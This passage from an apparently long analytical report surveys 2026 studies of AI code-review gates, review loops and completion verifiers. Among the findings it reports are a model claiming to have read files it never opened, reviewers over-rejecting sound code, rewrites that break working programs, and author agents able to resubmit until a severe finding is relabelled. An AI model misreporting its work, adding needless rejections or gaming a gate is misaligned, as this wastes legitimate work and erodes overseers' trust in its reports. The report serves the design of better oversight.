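Kumar's prompt told reviewers to aim for four to six issues per pull request, so few changes would get an empty report, however good the code was. The software around the model also affects what it finds. OpenAI's security plugin for Codex found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws in Yang and colleagues' study than the same model did in ordinary Codex, mostly because it reported nothing. Anthropic's security setup raised detection by 7.7 points, but it cost more and produced more findings to read.

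*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared reviews of 465 pull requests written by agents. The reviewers wrote as many comments on healthy code as on unhealthy code, as rated by a maintainability score from the company CodeScene. The number of comments rose with the number of separate design problems CodeScene counted but was unrelated to the overall score, so a gate shouldn't use the total number of findings to decide which of two changes is easier to maintain.

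A low count can also mean that the reviewer skipped files. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read about 100 configuration files in full. It had opened 78 of them and read 48 percent of the lines. The review missed the only planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm, which was in one of the 22 unopened files. If the gate relied on the reviewer's own report of its coverage, the record would show full coverage and no defect.

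Giving a reviewer more to read doesn't reliably help either. All eight of Kumar's models scored lower when the prompt included surrounding code and test outlines along with the change. These models received everything as one block of text, so the result may not apply to agents that choose which files to open.

### Running the same review again

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. They work for Snyk, which sells a security scanner, and they used its findings as the reference. Of the 158 Claude findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of Claude's 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

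A gate could run the review five times and count only the findings that appear in every run. In this experiment, that would have kept 85 percent of the findings that matched the scanner and 14 percent of the rest. It would also cost five times as much and discard some real defects.

A finding that recurs across runs can still be wrong, though. In one project, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never ran it. In another, all 25 runs reported the same kind of flaw where the scanner had found nothing, and Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right.

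The choice of model made a large difference. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.6 produced five findings outside the reference, each of which appeared at least twice. Sonnet 4.6 produced 60, and 37 of them appeared only once. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested several companies' models three times each, and none gave the same results every time. Gemini came close, but the study compares some of the others to a coin flip.

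### The border between high and medium

Two reviews that find the same defect may still rate its severity differently. Tal and colleagues didn't compare severity labels, and there is little direct evidence on this for code.

In a parallel case, *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) used a five-point scale to rate how badly chatbot conversations had gone wrong. A person checked 120 labels that a model had assigned and agreed with 98 percent of those at the bottom of the scale and 97 percent of those at the top, but changed 15 of the 19 labels one step below the top, raising eight to the top level and lowering seven. Overall agreement was still 0.97 out of 1 on a statistic that gives partial credit for near misses. A gate that allows no high findings gives no partial credit, so it is most sensitive to the labels on which people and models are likely to disagree.

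Suppose that a reviewer finds every problem but puts each one on the wrong side of the high-medium border 20 percent of the time, independently. With a limit of zero high findings and five medium ones, the gate makes these errors:

| Findings, correctly labelled | What the gate should do | Chance that it does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| One high | Block | 20% |
| Two high | Block | 4% |
| One medium | Release | 20% |
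| Three medium | Release | 49% |
| Five medium | Release | 67% |

One finding labelled too high is enough to block a change, but a false pass requires every high finding to be labelled too low. The rule therefore wrongly blocks many changes with several medium findings, and most of the changes it wrongly passes have a single serious defect. The invoice change, with its three medium findings, would go back to the author agent about half the time.

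Repeated reviews make this worse. If each new review replaces the old labels, an author agent can resubmit unrepaired work until its one high finding is relabelled as medium. Allowing only a named person to lower a severity prevents this, but mistaken increases then accumulate. A medium finding has a 67 percent chance of being raised to high within five reviews, and the named person has to be available to lower it again.

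Another option is to weight findings by severity and add them up. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scores reviewers by counting a critical finding as four points, a high one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as half. In a gate with these weights, confusing high with medium would shift the total by one point, which usually wouldn't affect the decision. But with a limit of five points, a change with only one critical finding would pass. A team could use weights for the lower levels and keep an absolute limit on critical findings.

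### Reviewers that reject sound work

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often models reject correct code, a tendency they call overcorrection. They collected more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models to judge whether each solution met its requirement without running the code.

When GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no, it rejected 26 percent of the correct solutions in HumanEval, one of the three task collections. The figure rose to 59 percent when it also had to explain a rejection, and to 73 percent when it had to propose a fix as well. From the first prompt to the last, its false rejections rose from 43 to 120, while its false acceptances of buggy code fell from four to none. The last prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so just being asked for them may have made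 the model stricter.

Review loops usually ask for explanations and fixes because the author agent needs them. A gate could use a separate call that asks only for a verdict, but that wouldn't help with every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections on the same tasks rose only from 26 to 36 percent under the fullest prompt, and Mistral Small became slightly more lenient when asked for an explanation.

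In 48 percent of the 4,190 explanations that Jin and Chen classified, the reviewer alleged a logic error, usually without an example that would show it. In another 14 percent, the reviewer relied on an unstated requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling reviewers to ignore style wouldn't solve the problem either. Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original code and the reviewer's fix. A gate could then count a finding only if the original fails a test that the fix passes, though it would miss any real defect that the tests don't exercise.

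Their tasks are short and most of their models are old, but newer reviewers also overcorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught 46 of 47 planted defects in the astrophysics toolkit, also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. The three GPT models in that comparison made 113 false rejections in total, and in every one they judged the tests inadequate. Some of those judgements may have been fair, since correct code can have weak tests. But each rejection used up one of the five submissions the pipeline allows, so a sound change could use up all five without any reviewer finding a fault in the code.

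### Another company's model as the reviewer

A rejection does more harm if it leads to a rewrite that breaks working code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured both the repair of faulty programs and the breaking of working ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, and returned either the original or a revised program. The reviewers couldn't run any code, and hidden tests determined whether a program was correct.

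| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

The skill of the reviewer relative to the writer seems to matter more than which company made the reviewer. Claude was better than Codex at reviewing both its own drafts and Codex's, and no combination of the two beat Claude working alone. Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse, although that result only just reached statistical significance.

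The value of a review also depends on how many drafts need fixing. Codex fixed 30 percent of Claude's failing drafts and broke 12 percent of the working ones. At those rates, a review raises the pass rate only if more than 29 percent of drafts fail, and fewer than 9 percent of Claude's drafts failed. If a team upgrades its author agent, a reviewer that used to raise the pass rate may therefore start to lower it.

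In the cases that Xiang and colleagues inspected by hand, helpful reviews usually repaired one small fault, while harmful ones replaced a working approach. For example, Codex discarded a correct method for computing a moving median and wrote another that failed. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it required a complete program every time. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking first whether the draft needs any change. A gate that receives findings and leaves the edits to the author agent might avoid some of these rewrites, but that agent could still act on a wrong finding.

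*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) found no effect from review by another provider's model. Of its 40 completed runs, the same four passed the hidden tests before and after the review. With only 12 issues from real projects, the study is too small to show that such reviews are useless.

Teams also use another company's model as the reviewer because they worry that a model will be lenient towards its own work. Xiang and colleagues' experiment can't show such favouritism, because the review prompt didn't reveal who had written the draft. A model might also miss the same errors when reviewing as it did when writing, but this effect looks modest in the experiment. Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, and Claude fixed 26 of them.

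### A critic for the reviewer

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and varied the arrangement of the roles. Without a review, the model passed 77 percent of 105 programming-contest problems. The rate was the same when a prompt said "You wrote this code" and asked for a critique, and when a separate reviewer examined the code as someone else's. Concealing the author therefore made no visible difference, but neither kind of review improved the pass rate. With two independent reviewers, the rate was 75 percent.

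Their own method adds a critic that checks the review. The reviewer and critic exchange arguments for at most five rounds, and the author agent edits the code only after they agree. The work is finished when they immediately agree that it has no flaws. This raised the pass rate to 87 percent. A system with three reviewers and a fourth agent to combine their opinions reached 82 percent, a difference of about five problems.

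The critic was less successful when the task was to write a good review. On 100 of Kumar's pull requests, Qiu and Gill scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of human-raised issues found with the share of comments that match one. The method with a critic scored 0.457, while the other three scored about 0.50. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The final report omitted the bug and appeared to show two reviewers in agreement.

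Qiu and Gill changed the prompts so that the critic had to agree with a finding, cite code that contradicted it, or raise a concern without such code. In the last case, the reviewer had to cite code to keep or drop the finding. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the group. However, they wrote the new prompts after studying failures on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to other code. Their scores also don't fit well with Kumar's. Kumar's best reviewer found 31 percent of the issues, which would limit its F1 to 0.47 even if every comment were correct. Either Sonnet 4.5 is a much better reviewer than his models or the two studies matched comments differently.

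The citation requirement is still a sensible addition to a release rule. A reviewer would have to name the lines that refute a finding before dropping it. A program can check that those lines exist in the current version, and a person can check the argument much faster than they could read the whole change.

On 500 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the original author agent passed 71.6 percent alone and 75.2 percent with a reviewer and critic, using about 4.5 times as many tokens. Overcorrection occurred here too. In one task, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, the critic didn't object that this was outside the task, and the author agent added code for it. The resulting patch failed its tests, while a smaller patch written without a review passed.

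### A count or an overall verdict

Research on clinical prediction appears to favour a count of labelled findings over a single overall verdict from the model, though a team might prefer the verdict because both the findings and their labels are unreliable. Meehl argued in 1954 that a formula usually predicts at least as well as a clinician, and a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues in 2000 supported him. The formula was clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinician in 6 to 16 percent.

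The results of those studies may not carry over to a release gate, because nobody in them was trying to satisfy the formula, as an author agent does. But an agent can also keep editing until a model reviewer gives a favourable verdict, so this objection weakens the case for counting but doesn't support using verdicts instead.

The formulas also tolerate errors better than a typical release rule. Wittman's electroshock scale combined so many variables that a mistake in one usually had little effect, but under a limit of zero high findings, a single wrong label can change the decision. A formula also removes the inconsistency in how a clinician combines information, whereas a rule that counts findings is still exposed to a reviewer that reports different ones on each run.

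None of these experiments compares a checklist with an overall verdict from the same reviewer on the same code. Jin and Chen came closest by comparing a bare verdict with one that required reasons. Requiring reasons mostly replaced false passes with false blocks. Yang and colleagues' method of grading reviews offers indirect support for checklists. Their judge model wrote three to six conditions that a correct diagnosis of each flaw had to meet, then checked the findings against them. Two Claude models using this method agreed on 96.9 percent of 2,143 reports. Pereira and colleagues' judge, which sorted comments using general instructions, matched the majority of three developers on only 71.7 percent of 60 comments. But the developers often disagreed with each other, and two related models can agree and both be wrong.

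An overall verdict works best on a narrow question, as in EvilGenie, where the judge only had to decide whether code was cheating. On a broad question, a reviewer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which reviewers often blocked a harmful change without identifying its flaw. This is enough to stop a release, but the author agent can't fix a flaw that nobody has described. The text under review can also sway a model reviewer, whether the reviewer gives a verdict or a list of findings.

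A gate can use fixed checks for the conditions that someone has written down and a model's verdict for the rest. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* tested this arrangement by switching off one check at a time. Without the model's review, most of the planted defects got through. The pipeline's developers chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer despite its 40 false rejections, because they cared most about catching defects. That may be a reasonable trade-off for scientific software, where a wrong result could end up in a published paper. A team that releases several times a day might prefer a reviewer that rejects less work, even if it misses more defects.

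## Experiments with whole review loops

A reviewer that does well on a single reading may do worse in a loop, because every repair changes the code that the next review covers. Several 2026 experiments ran complete loops. Some tested when a loop ends and whether the work has improved by then. Others took the release decision away from the author agent, and their results seem to conflict.

### Repairing until no bugs remain

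The simplest stop rule ends the loop when the model finds nothing more to fix. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) tested this rule on short C++ programs submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not, with 40 submissions for each of 20 problems. In each round, a model read the program, repaired anything it took to be a bug, and passed the result to the next round. It had no tests to run, no record of its earlier edits and no statement of the problem the program was meant to solve. Hidden tests checked whether each version worked.

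The repair rate, α, is the chance that one round turns a broken program into a working one. The damage rate, β, is the chance that it breaks a working program. A program that worked at the start has a repair rate too, because it may break in one round and recover later. These are the rates when the models always chose their most likely output:

| Model and form of repair | α, working at the start | β, working at the start | α, broken at the start | β, broken at the start |
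|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit per round | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file rewritten | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one edit per round | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file rewritten | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Damage exceeded repair everywhere except where Gemini rewrote programs that had started out broken. Whether another round helps also depends on how many programs already work. If that share is c, a round raises it only if

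(1 − c)α > cβ, or c < α / (α + β)

The threshold is 58 percent in Gemini's best case and below 25 percent in all the others. In the running example, 70 percent of changes are sound before any review, which is above all of these thresholds, so another round would do more harm than good.

The loops often ended for reasons that had little to do with whether the code was finished. In some runs the model declared that there were no bugs. In others it described a bug but then replaced the lines with identical ones, or tried to edit lines that weren't in the program. A harness that stops when the code stops changing would count all of these runs as successes.

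Other runs kept returning to earlier versions, especially when the model could make only one edit per round. In one of them, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a calculation and put it back in the next round, giving an explanation each time. Some cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one, so a round cap would release working or broken code depending on where in the cycle it fell. A gate can detect cycles with little extra work because it already needs the hash of each version. If the same hash comes up twice, the gate can stop the loop and call a person.

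Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's internal activity that separates programs it confidently labels buggy from those it confidently labels clean. When they shifted the activity away from "buggy", Qwen stopped making edits entirely, so every program stayed as it was, including the broken ones. A verdict of "no bugs found" can therefore depend as much on the model's tendency to label code buggy as on the state of the code.

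Both models are small and far behind current ones, and a model that doesn't know what a program is for has to guess what counts as a bug. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed each of its drafts once and broke only 3 of the 106 that worked. The rates in the table are probably much too pessimistic for a modern loop with a specification, but the threshold formula applies to any loop that keeps editing code that may already work.

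### One clean pass or two

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a loop that did end in a clean review. The loop checked the instructions for AEGIS, a pipeline of seven Claude agents that process a company's backlog of tickets. The instructions fill eight files, 7,152 lines in total, and tell the agents what to do and what data to exchange. Over about five weeks, other Claude agents audited the files for inconsistencies, with repairs between rounds, until an audit of all eight found none.

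| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read together | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Defects found | 15 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| High-severity defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The count fell overall but rose three times. One reason is that repairs can create new inconsistencies. For example, removing a setting from one file in round 5 made a changelog entry elsewhere wrong, which the audit found in round 6. Another reason is that the audit improved as the agents began to read files side by side. Calboreanu can't separate the two effects, and some of the variation may be noise from the model.

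All five high-severity defects were mismatches between files, which a reviewer reading one file at a time could not find. In round 8, the audit found that one agent wrote a field called `priority_score` while the next agent expected `fix_priority`. The second agent could have ended up with an empty list and no error message.

These counts are a good test of a release rule. A rule of "no critical or high findings" would have released the files after round 1, with up to five high-severity defects undiscovered. The fuller rule, which also allows at most five medium findings, would have released them by round 6 at the latest, with up to three still undiscovered. However, Calboreanu assigned the severities after the audit, and they are not very reliable. When a panel of four models relabelled 18 of the defects, its agreement with him on severity was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With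 so few defects, the true value could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.81.

Calboreanu stopped after one clean pass because another full audit would have been expensive, but he advises others to require two in a row. The running example shows what this can gain. Suppose that an author agent resubmits unrepaired work up to five times, and that each review comes back clean with probability m. The chance uₙ that n reviews contain no two clean ones in a row follows from

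uₙ = (1 − m)uₙ₋₁ + m(1 − m)uₙ₋₂, with u₀ = u₁ = 1

For a defective change, m is 0.2 and u₅ is 0.865, so 13.5 percent of defective changes get through instead of 67 percent. For a sound change, m is 0.9 and 98.7 percent get through. The chance that a released change has a defect is then:

| What the gate requires, within five attempts on unrepaired work | Independent reviews | Reviews that share a blind spot |
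|---|---|---|
| One clean review | 22.4% | 9.7% |
| Two clean reviews in a row | 5.5% | 9.3% |

The stricter rule helps a great deal if the reviews are independent, but hardly at all if they miss the same errors. It also blocks much less sound work than requiring two clean reviews out of two, which would block 19 percent of it.

A smaller experiment by Calboreanu includes misses of both kinds. He planted five defects in a 114-line specification and had models from four companies audit it three times each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed a field mismatch in one of three runs, so a second pass would probably have caught it. Grok 4.3 missed the same outdated reference in all three runs, so a second or third clean report from it would have added nothing. Similarly, in the main audit, two clean passes that read one file at a time would have given no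 information about mismatches between files. A second pass is more informative if it uses a different model or reads the files in a different combination.

### How many repairs are worthwhile

Most loops have a round cap, often three or five, chosen without much evidence. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, allowed up to ten repairs and measured how many tasks were complete after each one. They tested four published tools, one of them in two versions, and a plain chat with a model. The tasks were to write code, write tests or translate code into another language. After each failed attempt, one of three inexpensive models tried again using the error from a compiler or test run.

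Most of the improvement came in the first three or four repairs. If the average gains reported for each step compound, going from three repairs to ten raises the number of completed tasks by only 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the tools, but by about 26 percent for the plain chat, which was still improving after the tools had levelled off. The pattern of improvement depended more on the tool than on the model, so a team can't take its repair limit from another team's loop.

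One comparison suggests that the early rounds matter so much because they can supply information the model should have had from the start. When the first prompt for a tool called OpenCodeInterpreter included the tests, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6 percent. When the prompt left the tests out, the first repair mostly made up for that missing information, and the increase was 871 percent. Later repairs had little new information to work with, and the two versions improved at similar rates.

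These loops also stop as soon as the program passes, so the model cannot damage work that has already passed. That is a large advantage over a loop that continues until a reviewer has no more complaints. But for most of the tools, a completed task is one that passes the available checks, so some of the later gains could come from programs that fit the tests without solving the problem. Kiecker and colleagues also generally ran each configuration only once.

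For work without tests, such as a written report, a loop can watch for the point at which the drafts stop changing. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tried this on questions that require facts from several documents. One agent writes an answer, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats up to six times. Software converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, eₜ, and the distance from the previous draft is

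dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

The loop stops when this distance falls below 0.06 twice in a row. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the answer had grown from 16 words to 162 by the time the loop stopped in round 4.

On 60 questions, early stopping used 38 percent fewer tokens than six full rounds, and quality fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the noise. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because the critic never ended a loop early. Asking a judge model to score every draft more than doubled the cost without improving the answers.

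The best of the practical rules was to return the first draft. It scored 0.700, compared with 0.670 after six rounds, and cost 86 percent less, though the difference in quality could be due to chance. Picking the highest-scoring round for each question would have raised the average to 0.785. Shrivastava treats this as room for improvement, but some of the gain is probably not real. The scores came from a small, noisy judge model, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to select ones that are too high by chance, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

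This method doesn't transfer easily to code. The "+ 1" that Gemini kept adding and removing would barely change the measured meaning of a file, so the loop would look settled while the program alternated between two versions.

### A loop that ran out of rounds

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a run in which the reviewers found the defect but the author agent couldn't repair it. The company sells application security software, and the article covers only this run, chosen because it went wrong. The task was to make users confirm a change of email address with their password and a code sent to the old address. The author agent built this correctly but left in place an older route that let anyone change the address without confirmation.

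A security reviewer reported the bypass immediately. The author agent then rejected every request on the old route that included an email address, which broke other parts of the program that routinely sent back the whole user record. The agent fixed the breakage in the next round, and four reviewers then reported the bypass again, among seven blocking findings. After three rounds and about half an hour, the loop reached its cap with the bypass still present and 37 findings open, seven of them blocking.

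Contrast Security blames the wording of the reviews. One reviewer wanted the program to reject the email field, another to remove it and a third to ignore it. Each instruction leads to slightly different code, and the author agent received them all in one flat list. If that diagnosis is right, a coordinator that merged duplicate findings, as Cloudflare's does, and then gave the agent a single instruction might have solved the problem. The repair also required two distant functions to behave consistently, which is hard for an agent that edits one file at a time.

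The company says that most of its other runs finished cleanly, but gives no figures. It advises calling a person whenever the number of blocking findings fails to fall between two rounds. This would have ended the email run earlier. But the same rule, applied to all findings in Calboreanu's audit, would have triggered three calls in a loop that later finished. That may be acceptable if somebody is available, but seven reports of one bypass should at least be counted as one defect.

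### Taking the decision away from the author agent

All of these loops still need a way to decide that the work is finished. If the author agent reports that its code is "tested" and "reviewed", a loosely built loop may accept the report without checking it. In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) built a controller that treats such reports as claims. It moves work to the next stage only if there is recent evidence, tied to the current version of the source, that a program can verify. They use "proof" to mean evidence that meets this requirement, and they state that it doesn't establish that the program is correct.

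Their main experiment had 9,240 runs and compared several ways of controlling the loop. The outcome of interest was how often a loop carried forward work that passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones. The figures come from runs with injected faults:

| Arrangement | Bad work carried forward | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop with a compute budget | 31 of 1,800 | 1.7% |
| Loop with an added reviewer | 14 of 1,800 | 0.8% |
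| Loop in which the review is an enforced gate | 2 of 1,800 | 0.1% |

Adding a reviewer prevented 17 of the 31 failures. Making its review binding prevented another 12, even though binding and non-binding review used nearly the same amount of computing. Binding review probably helped because an agent can carry on after an objection if nothing stops it.

The gate's absolute gain over the plain loop was small, at 1.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5). The experiment used one family of models and only 24 tasks. If every arrangement ran each task equally often, there were 75 runs per task, so one or two awkward tasks could account for most of the failures.

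Huang and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly. It handled all ten of their scenarios without wrongly marking work as finished, and it rejected 18 kinds of tampering with the evidence. Even if the scenarios are typical of real use, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. *Loop Engineering* (2026) reports one case in a deployed system where a similar workflow stopped when its approval and build results no longer matched the code.

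### A gate that approved nothing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, built a stricter system on the same principle and got a very different result. Only one program, the State Gateway, can record that a task has advanced. A worker agent edits the code, a reviewer agent inspects that exact version, and a controller agent passes tasks between them. Every report must carry matching identifiers for the task, the message that assigned it, the version of the code and the role of the sender. Before final approval, the gateway also needs outside confirmation that the agents' wake-up timer is off.

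The experiment used 20 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, with 30 minutes for each attempt. Hidden tests then scored whatever code existed, whether or not the system had approved it. Two of the 60 runs produced no valid score.

| Arrangement | Bugs fixed | Reached LoopSkill's final approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | Not applicable |
| Coding agent and independent reviewer | 11 of 19 | Not applicable |
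| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

LoopSkill blocked seven correct repairs and twelve incorrect ones. None of the recorded reasons was a defect in the code. Eight runs stopped because a report didn't match the stored version or had the wrong format, and six because the system couldn't identify the task or agent. Three were still waiting to confirm that a message was delivered. In the other two, an agent broke a rule during startup or tried to open a private file.

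A long series of strict checks can produce this result even if each is easy to satisfy. The paper lists 12 conditions for an acceptable result. If a run met each of them 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 14 percent of runs would meet them all.

The comparison between arrangements is weak evidence. The team planned 140 runs but cut that to 60 after seeing interim results, and it calls the study exploratory for that reason. On the 18 tasks with a valid score for both, the coding agent with a reviewer fixed four bugs that LoopSkill missed, and LoopSkill fixed none that the coding agent with a reviewer missed. If the two were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. The failure to approve anything is stronger evidence. Zero approvals out of 19 suggests a true approval rate below about 15 percent, at least with this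 version and time limit.

Zhao and colleagues think the mistake in LoopSkill was to make language models do clerical work, such as copying long identifiers and choosing among three different hashes. They don't recommend loosening its checks. The surrounding software can fill in all the identifiers and hashes, so the model only has to deal with the bug. This seems right, and it fits the earlier advice that a gate should compute the hash itself.

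### A verifier that was right twice

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a multi-agent system with two verifiers. One decides whether to accept an agent's claim that a task is complete. It can't edit the work, so it can't repair a borderline case and then approve its own repair. The other, the Policy/Governance Verifier, checks whether the claim followed the rules, for example whether the task has an owner and the evidence is attached. It runs in shadow mode, meaning the system records its verdicts but doesn't act on them.

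The first verifier approved 1,791 of 1,800 claims with a known outcome, or 99.5 percent, but nearly all the claims were artificial or came from test sessions. Only 17 came from production work, and the verifier blocked eight of them. That sample is too small to show whether those eight blocks were typical. Nguyen and Tran warn against reading the 99.5 percent as a success rate for tasks.

The governance verifier would have blocked 518 of 2,044 cases, and two of those blocks were correct. None of the 1,526 cases it would have let through turned out to be a false success. Enforcing the blocks would have held up about a quarter of the work to catch two bad cases, so Nguyen and Tran kept the verifier advisory. Its accuracy may be somewhat better than this. No final outcome was available for 496 of the cases, so some of the other 516 blocks may be unresolved rather than wrong.

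The perfect record on safe cases isn't very informative either. If only two cases in the set were bad, a verifier that approved everything would also have been right 99.9 percent of the time.

### Why the results differ

In *Proof-or-Stop*, an enforced gate appears to have almost no downside, while LoopSkill's results make one look unusable. Part of the difference is in what the two experiments counted. Huang and colleagues' main measure is the amount of bad work carried forward, so a gate that refused everything would score a perfect zero, and LoopSkill would have looked excellent. LoopSkill's own study counted bugs fixed and runs finished, and a gate that approved everything would do well on those measures.

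A fair comparison needs all four outcomes. LoopSkill's results and the governance verifier's shadow verdicts can be sorted this way:

| | Sound work approved | Sound work blocked | Bad work approved | Bad work blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopSkill | 0 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Governance verifier, if enforced | 1,526 | 516, some with no known outcome | 0 | 2 |

Neither approved any bad work, but LoopSkill managed this only because it approved nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from distributed computing. Safety means that the system never does something it shouldn't, and liveness means that it eventually does what it should. A gate that approves nothing is safe but lacks liveness. Their proposed scorecard would report correctness, the share of runs that reach each stage, and both kinds of error when someone deliberately feeds the gate faulty evidence.

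A gate in these systems can be strict about defects, for instance by allowing no high-severity findings, or about paperwork, by requiring every identifier to match. Strict paperwork checks protect against real failures, such as accepting a clean review of an old version. But if agents often get the paperwork wrong for innocent reasons, a team learns almost nothing about the code from a block. LoopSkill blocked good and bad repairs at the same rate, so its verdicts gave no information about which repairs worked.

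The time limit made this worse. LoopSkill's agents had to set up the task, exchange reports, go through review and get final approval in the same 30 minutes that the ordinary agent could spend entirely on the bug. Even the simpler arrangement with a reviewer fixed fewer bugs than the agent alone, although the difference is too small to mean much. On a two-day task, half an hour of checking would matter far less, but there would also be more handovers at which a run could get stuck. Zhao and colleagues say only a new study of long tasks can settle this.

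The share of blocks that are right also depends on how many cases are bad. The governance verifier raised a false alarm on about 25 percent of the sound cases, assuming every case without a known outcome was sound. With only two bad cases in 2,044, nearly all of its blocks had to be wrong. If 30 percent of the cases had been bad, as in the running example, and it had caught all of them, 63 percent of its blocks would have been right. Huang and colleagues injected faults into the runs they compared, so there was far more for their gate to catch than there would be in routine work.

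### What a refusal may cost

Whether a gate is worth having depends on the harm it prevents and the good work it holds up. Suppose that a false pass does harm H, that a sound release is worth V, and that the gate prevents a share x of false passes but also loses a share y of sound releases, both as shares of all the work. The gate pays for itself if

Hx > Vy

In the results above, *Proof-or-Stop* prevented bad work in 1.6 percent of runs and, on different tasks, LoopSkill fixed 21 percentage points fewer bugs than the coding agent with a reviewer. A hypothetical gate with both effects would be worthwhile only if a false pass did at least about 13 times as much harm as a sound release does good. If the gate also refused to approve the agent's successful fixes, as LoopSkill did, the required ratio would rise to about 36.

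Much of this loss can be avoided if refused work goes to someone who can release it. Seven of LoopSkill's refusals blocked correct repairs, and a person with the test results might have approved each one in a few minutes. But a person who has to clear 516 mistaken blocks to find two real problems will soon stop reading them carefully. A high rate of false blocks can therefore lead reviewers to release faulty work later.

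The balance can also shift after a team has set it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes two ways a gate decays as the code around it changes. Its reference data may become outdated, causing it to reject legitimate work, and people complain. The structure of the files it inspects may also change, leaving a check that still runs but no longer tests anything, and nobody notices. The paper predicts that this silent decay is more common and proposes an experiment to test that, but has not yet shown it. It suggests regularly running a fixed set of good and bad examples through the gate, which would catch both kinds of decay.

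Running a new gate in shadow mode is an easy way to estimate its false blocks before it can delay any work. It would have exposed LoopSkill's problem within a few runs. Shadow mode is less useful for estimating false passes, because the author agent has no reason to work around a gate that can't stop it.

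## Records from companies and software projects

The experiments tested gates on tasks that researchers had chosen. Companies also publish records of gates on everyday work. These records cover far more changes but rarely include a second check on whether the released code was sound. One of the most detailed is Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (April 2026).

### Seven reviewers and a coordinator

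The coordinator agent can call seven reviewers, which cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering standards, and whether AGENTS.md is still accurate. Each reviewer labels its findings critical, warning or suggestion. A problem is critical if it will cause an outage or if an attacker could exploit it. The prompts also list what not to report, such as theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts.

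Besides merging duplicates and judging severity, the coordinator drops findings that it considers speculative, trivial or false. If it is unsure, it reads the source code. It then applies a rubric:

| What the coordinator is left with | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Only suggestions | Approve with comments |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
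| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw the system's earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Block the merge |

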